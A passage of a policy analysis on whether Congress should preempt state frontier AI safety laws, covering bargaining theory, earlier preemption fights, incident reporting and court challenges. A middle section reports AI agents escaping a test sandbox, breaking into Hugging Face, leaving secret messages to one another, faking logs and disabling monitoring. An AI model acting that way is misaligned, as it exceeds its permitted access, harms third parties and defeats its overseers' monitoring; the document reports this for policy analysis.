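If this is all the industry wants, Congress has little to offer frontier developers. The three state laws already share a computing threshold, a revenue threshold and most of their text. Reverse federalism, OpenAI's name for getting large states to pass matching laws, would provide the harmony Schruers wants without a federal bill. On the same panel, EPIC's Alan Butler made the related proposal that Congress match the strongest state protections and that courts use ordinary conflict preemption to resolve direct contradictions between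 state and federal rules.

But a company that is comfortable with current state laws can still worry about future ones, because matching laws stay uniform only until one legislature amends its own. Developers also have reason to dislike strict laws even when every state has the same one, and only preemption would protect them from that.

Some of the industry's behavior fits this second motive better. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, used money from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz to block state AI rules in the midterms and punish lawmakers who promoted them. A group that cared only about uniformity would have less reason to punish a legislator for copying California. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment,"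 according to Broadband Breakfast, but he signed it. CCIA's request fits either motive, since SB 5 both added to companies' burden and made state rules more varied.

CCIA also represents many technology companies that do not train frontier models. Schruers's examples concerned age verification and product definitions, which the three frontier laws don't cover and which the FRONTIER Act would largely leave to the states. His remarks are therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google would concede to be free of SB 53 and its successors.

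Advocates lose leverage when state laws converge, but they regain some of it if industry fears future laws. In the third row of the invented numbers, where state laws match, industry's no-deal outcome is worth 7. If industry sees an even chance that state laws will conflict again, that value falls to 5.5 and the advocates' share of a deal rises from 4.5 to 5.25, recovering half of what they lost. Their share would rise further if the new laws were also more protective.

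This is why the length and scope of preemption matter so much. On the same panel, Fiefia objected to the federal proposal's three-year preemption, calling that period "a lifetime in AI." A ban on future state laws would do little for a developer that only wanted relief from differences among current ones, but a great deal for one that expects stricter laws after a serious incident. Advocates should seek concessions in proportion to that benefit.

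### What the model leaves out

Bargaining in Congress fits none of Nash's assumptions, which were two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Companies know their own compliance costs much better than advocates do, and have reason to exaggerate them. Advocates disagree among themselves about how soon a catastrophe could happen, and so about how much harm a delay would do.

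The negotiation also involves more than two parties. The June draft drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter." An agreement between OpenAI and Encode AI on an audit clause is unlikely to change his mind. A deal that benefits both developers and safety advocates can still fail because it offers nothing to unions or to members of Congress who object to preemption on principle. Concessions to win their support would reduce the gain from a deal, which is already small under matching laws.

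Legislators have aims that are missing from the model, in which the two negotiators care only about the contents of the deal. In November, some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. A sponsor may want a bill with her name on it even if its terms are poor, and another member may prefer to leave the issue unresolved and campaign on it in the next election.

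Neither side can make fully binding promises. Advocates can't guarantee that state legislators will stop passing laws, which is one reason industry wants a statute instead of an informal agreement. Congress can't stop a later Congress from weakening the federal duties while leaving preemption in place. An administration could also leave the duties in law but give the new regulator no staff. Advocates should therefore discount the federal duties for the risk that they won't be carried out, whereas developers would benefit from preemption from the day it took effect. The statute could reduce this imbalance with, for example, a clause that restores state authority if the federal audits don't begin on time.

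The model's most serious omission may be that developers can sometimes get preemption without the advocates' agreement. In the model, the state laws stay as they are if the two sides fail to agree, but Congress can pass a bill that safety advocates oppose if enough members vote for it. In the example of the clashing laws, a deal gave each side 6 points. If there is also an even chance that Congress will respond to failed talks by enacting weak preemption, which leaves advocates with 0 and industry with 11, the no-deal outcomes become 2 for advocates and 7.5 for industry. The advocates' share of a negotiated deal then drops from 6 to 3.25.

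Conflicting state laws can make that danger worse. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) observed that Colorado's AI Act generated considerable political support for broad preemption before it took effect, because critics found it burdensome and hard to comply with. Passing state laws that conflict as much as possible, a strategy the table might suggest to advocates seeking maximum leverage, works only if their allies can block a hostile bill.

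In late 2025 they had that power in the Senate. Bullock calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, and inferred that any realistic moratorium would have to come with some federal AI policy. He also warned against preempting state laws before writing the federal rules, because Congress would then have less political incentive to write them. In the model's terms, preempting first takes away what advocates can trade before they get anything in return.

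### Four earlier bargains over state law

Advocates in other fields have tried to turn state laws into federal ones, with mixed results.

Vermont enacted its law on labeling genetically modified food in May 2014, and it took effect on July 1, 2016. Vermont is a small market, but Fu and Phillips-Robins found that about half the states had similar bills or ballot initiatives pending. Connecticut and Maine had already passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them. The industry worried more about similar laws taking effect in other states than about Vermont alone.

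In July 2015, the House passed a bill that combined preemption with voluntary labeling. A Senate version failed to get the votes to end debate in March 2016. Meanwhile, several large food companies, including General Mills, announced that they would label their products nationwide. Congress then passed a compromise, the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which President Obama signed on July 29, 2016. It required disclosure nationwide but let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package, and it included no federal fines for failing to disclose.

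In the final bill, labeling advocates lost Vermont's plain wording, and no state could restore it. They gained a mandatory scheme in place of the voluntary one the House had passed. Vermont's law probably caused much of that change, because its start date pressured companies to compromise. But the law was not enough to secure a strong standard, and 63 senators voted for the final bill despite opposition from many advocates.

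The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was so hard to use that the Environmental Protection Agency restricted only a handful of existing chemicals under it. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos. States filled part of the gap. California had required warnings about toxic chemicals since the 1980s, and Maine and Washington passed laws on chemicals in children's products in 2008. Chemical manufacturers had long been content with the federal law, but they came to support reforming it as state restrictions multiplied.

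A bipartisan Senate bill in 2013 would have broadly preempted state chemical rules. California officials and Senator Barbara Boxer fought it, and later drafts preserved more state authority. The final law passed the House 403 to 12, and President Obama signed it on June 22, 2016. It requires EPA to evaluate the risks of existing chemicals by fixed deadlines, without considering cost in the evaluation. It also preserves state restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016, and California's older warning law.

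In exchange, states generally may not adopt new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while EPA is evaluating it. Once EPA reaches a final decision, they generally may not adopt new restrictions that address the risks it considered. States can apply for waivers and may still require information that EPA does not. Environmental groups disagreed about whether this was worth it. The Environmental Defense Fund backed the law, while the Environmental Working Group opposed it. The advocates who accepted the bargain gave up some of the states' ability to act first and gained a federal program with real powers, which EPA used in 2024 to ban the last form of asbestos still imported into the United States. Of the four cases, this is the closest to what supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope for.

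California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018. The law took effect in January 2020, and that November voters strengthened it and created an agency to enforce it. Companies began asking Congress for a single national law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, with both votes against it cast by Californians. The bill contained protections that California's law lacked, but it would have overridden much of that law. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law, and she never brought it to a vote in the full House.

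Congress tried again in April 2024 with a draft American Privacy Rights Act. House leaders objected to it, and a House committee cancelled its planned vote in June. By then more than fifteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, many weaker than California's and based on similar text.

Californians kept their existing privacy protections, and their state could continue to strengthen them, while people in most other states got no comprehensive privacy law. The episode shows how a good no-deal outcome for some people can prevent an agreement that would help others. It also resembles the third row of the invented table, because defenders of California's law had much to lose from preemption, many companies had adapted to a group of similar state laws, and neither side offered enough to change the other's mind. Besides preemption, the dispute over whether individuals could sue was also an obstacle.

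When Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967, it allowed only California to seek a waiver, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount. A decade later, Congress allowed other states to copy California's standards. California used its authority in 2002 to pass the country's first law on greenhouse gases from cars, and more than a dozen states adopted its rules. Carmakers sued, and the Bush administration refused the waiver in December 2007, which kept the rules from taking effect.

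President Obama ordered a review of that refusal soon after taking office. In May 2009 he announced an agreement among the federal government, California and the carmakers. New federal standards for model years 2012 to 2016 would bring average fuel economy to about 35.5 miles per gallon, close to what California had wanted. California would treat carmakers that met the federal standards as meeting its own rules, and the carmakers would drop their lawsuits. EPA granted the waiver the following month.

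Advocates gained a national standard roughly as strict as California's and lost very little, because the state kept its authority and conceded only a few model years. They were also lucky that the new president supported their aims and that General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal money to survive. EPA and the Transportation Department could set the standards under existing law, so Congress did not have to pass anything. A frontier AI bargain would need Congress, because broadly preempting the state laws takes a statute.

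State laws improved federal terms in three of these cases, if a mandatory label with a scannable code counts as an improvement. How much they improved the terms seems to have depended mostly on who could block a bad bill. Boxer and her allies could hold up the chemicals bill until its preemption clause was narrowed, and California could refuse to recognize the federal car standards. Supporters of Vermont's food labeling law could delay a bill in March 2016 but could not stop one in July. The merits of the state rule also mattered. Few experts defended mandatory food labels on safety grounds, while even the industry found the weaknesses of the 1976 chemicals law hard to deny.

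Blocking power alone does not produce a deal, because industry must also want the federal rule enough to make concessions for it. Pelosi had plenty of blocking power in 2022, and no federal law resulted. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for a compromise is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become deeply entrenched. The state frontier AI laws have multiplied without conflicting much, so developers' willingness to make concessions depends largely on what they expect states to do next.

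## Whether matching state laws already work as a national standard

Developers have less to gain from a federal law if state laws already give them one set of rules across the country. The three laws come close to a de facto national standard for what developers publish, but they fall well short of one for incident reporting and enforcement, as an attack by OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

### How one state's rule reaches the others

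California can require that pork sold there come from pigs raised under certain conditions, and a farmer in another state can build separate pens to supply that market. Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that AI developers have no such option, because training a second frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking and each training run may last several months. A state rule that changes how a company trains its model therefore changes the model everyone else gets. Frazier objects that such rules give state legislators power over people who cannot vote for them, and he would leave the regulation of frontier model development to Congress.

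His argument works best against laws that dictate how to train a model, whereas a developer could comply with SB 53 without changing any training run. SB 53 reaches other states more simply, because people in Ohio can read a framework on a company's website as easily as people in California can, and the framework describes how the whole company handles its models. If a developer has committed to a particular test before release, it runs the test once, and users in every state get the tested model.

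Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* concludes that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard," because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. It compares SB 53 to California's privacy law, but the argument is probably stronger for AI safety. A company can check where its users live and offer privacy rights only to Californians, but it would struggle to run a separate safety process for them.

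The duties that spread this way are to publish a framework, follow it, issue a transparency report with each new model, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The effects of other duties mostly stay within the state. Incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so officials in other states do not see them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis. As a result, some of the most useful information does not reach the rest of the country.

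Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Another state's attorney general could perhaps use a consumer-protection law against a company that lied in its framework, but could not enforce SB 53's duty to follow the framework. California's whistleblower protections also may not cover an engineer in Seattle, even if she works on the same model as a protected colleague in San Francisco.

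One state willing to enforce its law may be enough, since a company that California penalizes will presumably fix the problem everywhere. But until New York's law takes effect in January 2027, people in the other 49 states depend on California's attorney general to act.

### Reverse federalism in OpenAI's words

OpenAI has built a lobbying strategy on this mechanism, though it started by asking California for much less than the state enacted. On August 12, 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) published a letter urging him to align state rules with federal and international ones. It wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already done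 both, so California would have required nothing new of it. OpenAI also proposed that California create a national model for other states.

Newsom did not get a bill like that, since SB 53 defers to federal rules only on incident reporting. OpenAI supported the bill only after he signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It has since backed the New York and Illinois laws.

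OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in a May 2026 interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that the strategy was for big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard." He said California and New York were going to regulate anyway, so the only question was how. He called their governors "incredibly important" because they worried that their states would lose some of the AI economy if they passed a strict law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions.

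Lehane said he had modeled the plan on the tech industry's campaign for nearly identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, especially because they prevented individuals from suing. Lehane answered that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong safety rules this time.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 53 and had watered down New York's law by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Calvin is an interested party, since OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but his account fits what happened to New York's June 2025 text. He was surprised when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that required audits, because he had expected it to seek a copy of the first two laws without them. Anthropic was reportedly backing a competing Illinois bill, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its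 Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*.

By July 15, 2026, audits were part of OpenAI's official list. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named three core elements on which states should keep aligning:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments that the developer makes public;
- reporting of serious safety incidents;
- independent audits.

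In the statement, Lehane also discourages states from adding much else. He accepts that legislators sometimes add provisions to win votes, but warns that without discipline this will lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. He does not want states to manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he would leave to federal experts.

Advocates can point out that OpenAI has now publicly accepted a standard stricter than the laws of California and New York, so it would find it awkward to oppose audits in a federal bill. But its warning about creep suggests that it cares about how strict the shared text is, as well as whether the states' laws match.

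### The compliance record

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Anyone can check whether a developer has posted a framework, but that reveals little about the law's effect, because the leading companies were already publishing such documents. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," as Mission Local reported. Her remark does not show that any company has broken the law, only that even a senior legislator has little information about compliance.

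Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at the same hearing that his office had opened a secure portal for the reports SB 53 requires. Bauer-Kahan asked whether any had come in. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents but gave no number, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The public will have no official count until the office publishes its first annual summary, in 2027 at the earliest.

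### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents Snow mentioned were the first serious test of the law. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

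Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, the day after Lehane published his statement. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. About 700 agents had joined the attack.

Within days, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI tested the attack against the definition of a critical safety incident that all three states share. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* found that the attack could qualify only under the category for a model that deceives its developer, because the other categories require more serious injury or damage than it caused. California's legislature had narrowed some of those other categories to incidents that result in harm while amending SB 53. The deception category has three elements.

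One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A late-August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, strengthened the case that they had. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

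The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Almost any advance in capability makes a billion-dollar cyberattack somewhat easier to imagine, so showing that hundreds of agents coordinated a break-in may not be enough to satisfy it.

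The Office of Emergency Services decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Snow testified that it "did not meet the threshold" and that the information had come from voluntary public disclosure. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Snow testified before METR published its findings about the logs, and those findings may make the question harder to decide than it seemed to him.

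The biggest problem with treating the matching state laws as a national standard is that all three have the same gap. Even if New York's law had been in force in July, its 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. Matching laws save developers work, but they also mean no state covers incidents that the others miss. New York may be able to close the gap first, because its new office can add reporting requirements by rule.

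Even a mandatory report would have contained little information, since the laws require not much more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would prefer that developers report unexpected events and security failures before anyone is hurt, and that officials have the power to demand details later. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than anything SB 53 would have produced.

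Voluntary disclosure also has weaknesses. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, a Reuters report, says AI firms often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In a new disclosure policy published in September, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency, but it can presumably change that policy at any time.

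A later episode looks closer to the statutory definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary use, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI also sent the state a report.

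### Enforcement under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September without waiting for a better incident definition, and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. His announcement, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), says the department monitors the industry's compliance with California law in general but does not mention SB 53.

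On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance. Neither depends on a frontier AI statute. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a violation of SB 53 might support part of that claim, but press accounts mention no such allegation.

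The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 such incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, although courts may count violations in other ways. More importantly, Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

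OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and said it was cooperating with Bonta's office. But his office complains that the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

Other states are also relying on general statutes. Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that has sought information from OpenAI about the attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A coalition of attorneys general cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, quoted by City & State PA (2026). Attorneys general can put pressure on OpenAI even in states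 with no frontier AI law, such as Texas and Utah.

There is little public record of enforcement under SB 53 and more under older laws. Advocates would keep those older laws if talks failed, and probably also after a deal that preempted only frontier AI rules. They should therefore watch whether a federal preemption clause covers general consumer-protection and nuisance suits.

### Whether the laws are still converging

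Five weeks after Lehane warned against policy creep, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The Next Web reports that the proposal would define such an incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would presumably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would add no coverage for an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring without affecting another company.

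Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He questioned the name of OpenAI's strategy, saying the strategy "seems kinda like normal federalism to me." The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time.

California's legislature had meanwhile sent Newsom bills that would bring the state's law closer to Illinois's. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that on September 9 OpenAI endorsed four bills awaiting his decision. They included SB 813, which Nair describes as mandating independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. The article appears to be machine-written, so its account of what the bills require is weak evidence. In October, CBS News' *California attorney general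 subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, but it did not name them. It also reported that he had issued an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

If California does require outside assessments, the state laws would converge on a stricter standard, with OpenAI's support. But audits are harder to share between states than incident reports, because two states might disagree about who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, and what the company must publish. A developer could have to pay for two audits of the same framework. Audit requirements could thus create the patchwork that the existing laws have mostly avoided, which would give developers a stronger reason to seek a federal rule.

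Some bills in other states copy California's law, but Gounardes's proposal in New York would go well beyond OpenAI's list. The legislators behind the three enacted laws also work together. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* reports that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois made that call jointly. Mission Local describes Wiener and Bores as seeking a slowdown in frontier development. Developers who want only the three core elements have reason to worry, because legislators who coordinate can keep their laws alike while making all of them stricter.

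### What states cannot supply

Even if every state adopted the Illinois law, some powers would be missing. Lehane, the main promoter of reverse federalism, evidently does not regard it as a complete substitute for federal law. He now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and he expects the opportunity to come early in 2027 with the new Congress.

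The clearest gap in state laws is testing that requires classified information. To judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon, evaluators may need to compare its answers with information that governments keep secret. A state can require an independent audit, but it cannot give the auditor access to that information. Lehane makes this argument for federal testing, though his employer, OpenAI, has an interest in states doing less. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws, similarly think that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security matters, and that the federal government will take the lead when serious concerns arise.

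Emergency powers over a model are a less clear-cut case. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model at short notice, and none of the three state laws gives an official that power. California could perhaps create it, and an order against a company based in San Francisco would have effects far beyond the state. Bonta has already asked a court to change how OpenAI operates, although he sued four months after the attack. But a state has much less power over a developer whose staff and computers are elsewhere. At most it could probably keep that developer's model off its own market, while the rest of the country continued to use it.

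No state can act as the single national recipient of incident reports either. Three offices will soon receive them, and a pattern that spans several companies will be easier to miss if each office sees only part of it. California's office says it coordinates with federal agencies such as the FBI, but Arnold and Llerena find that some state laws restrict sharing what states learn about companies' internal use of models. They also note that the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements. A federal agency would be a more natural partner for those exchanges than an emergency office in California or Illinois.

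Congress could provide all of these powers without overriding any state law. It could fund classified testing at CAISI, give the Commerce Department authority to suspend a model, and require developers to report incidents to one federal office. Advocates who give up state authority in exchange for these powers would therefore be making a political concession to win developers' support.

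## How secure the state laws are

State laws give advocates leverage only if developers expect the laws to last. If a court struck them down, or legislatures repealed them under pressure, developers would get much of what preemption offers without conceding anything. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued two states.

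As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. This is less certain for Illinois's SB 315, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, so a developer would have little reason to sue yet.

### The executive order

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force a month later in a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The memo lists three possible grounds for a suit: the state law is illegal, it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or existing federal regulations override it. The Commerce Department reviews state laws and refers those it considers too burdensome to the task force.

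Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the task force cannot displace a state law without persuading a judge. No federal statute bars states from regulating AI the way one bars them from regulating airline prices. The claim that federal regulations already override the frontier laws looks especially weak, because no federal regulation requires developers to publish safety frameworks or report critical safety incidents. Congress's failure to act therefore gives the state laws some protection.

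The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI Act, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The act required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex but exempted some efforts to increase diversity.

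The Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado's AI law would not work against the frontier laws, which have nothing to do with race or sex. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* explains that the department joined that case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act that lets it intervene in equal protection litigation. So to challenge SB 53, it would probably have to bring its own suit and rely on interstate commerce or preemption. It has not tested either theory against a state AI law.

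The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, specifically the funds not needed to build networks. A state that lost this money could still keep its AI law. It could also sue, because the Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear in the statute, and the statute that created BEAD doesn't mention AI laws.

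States and their allies have won a preliminary ruling in a similar dispute. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that a federal court in Virginia barred the administration from cutting off more than $10 million to an association of motor vehicle administrators that might refuse to share drivers' data. The case concerns a different program, but the ruling suggests that courts will not automatically allow funding cuts meant to pressure states.

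### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would use this ban against some state AI laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes the theory that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state law. A state law that requires such deception would conflict with the federal ban. The proposal concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

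EPIC answered in its comments that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law," Broadband Breakfast reported. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a binding regulation, if Congress has given it the power to issue one. In a policy statement, an agency only explains how it reads the law and plans to enforce it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a regulation, that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. The FTC's claim would have even weaker legal support, because it would not accompany a regulation.

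The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the FTC's proposal for a different reason. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and they want the FTC to withdraw it.

Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, it would have trouble applying it to SB 53, because the law does not tell developers how their models must answer. A company may train its model to refuse questions about making pathogens, but it chooses that measure itself and describes its approach in a public framework. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the legal risk comes from changes that companies do not clearly disclose.

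The proposal's main example was a Colorado law that the state had repealed seven weeks earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC had still not adopted the proposed statement at the end of November.

### Commerce beyond a state's borders

A company could challenge the frontier laws more directly by arguing that one state is regulating the whole country. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

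xAI made two arguments of this kind against Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. One was that the act reached any AI system that affected even a single Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it. The other relied on the *Pike* balancing test, under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

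The main obstacle to these arguments is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rule in 2023. The producers had argued that the rule effectively controlled farming in other states, but the Court rejected the idea that such effects make a law almost automatically invalid. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) argued to a House subcommittee that AI is different because state rules on training would change the model itself, whereas the pork rule did not change the product, since "a pig is a pig."

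This objection largely doesn't apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed eleven days after Frazier testified, because the law leaves training to the developer. Frazier would even let states require disclosure "in particular contexts," although he seems to mean rules on how people use AI. A challenger using the *Pike* test would also have to explain why publishing these documents is so burdensome when the leading companies were already doing it voluntarily.

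State laws are easier to defend against this kind of claim when they match, because a developer can satisfy several states with much the same paperwork. Conflicting laws would give advocates more leverage in Congress, but they would give developers a better case in court. Illinois's audit requirement is probably easier to challenge than a duty to publish a framework, since an audit costs more and a second state could require a different one. The minimum standards that Gounardes proposed in New York would be even easier to challenge, because a developer might have to change its model to meet them.

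### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. This limit may be the most serious legal threat to SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

The closest court test so far is a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires companies to disclose information about the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A district court refused to block the law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was pending in the spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. SB 53 is easier to defend against a trade-secrets complaint than AB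 2013 because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

Even if companies can redact what they publish, they could still object that the state is forcing them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the requirement probably compelled companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. A frontier developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as contested. California would reply that a safety framework describes a company's own procedures for making a product, and courts give states more room to require factual statements about products. It is hard to predict which argument the Ninth Circuit would find more persuasive.

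Tech companies have been willing to bring free speech cases against these states. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued New York on November 13 over mandatory warning labels on social media, as Reuters' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’* reports. It filed a similar suit against California in October, and a federal judge blocked a comparable Colorado law the year before. Nobody has sued over SB 53. One reason may be that frontier developers write their own frameworks, whereas the warning-label laws make platforms display a message the state has approved. Another may be that SB 53 requires little, and a company that fought it in court would look as if it had something to hide.

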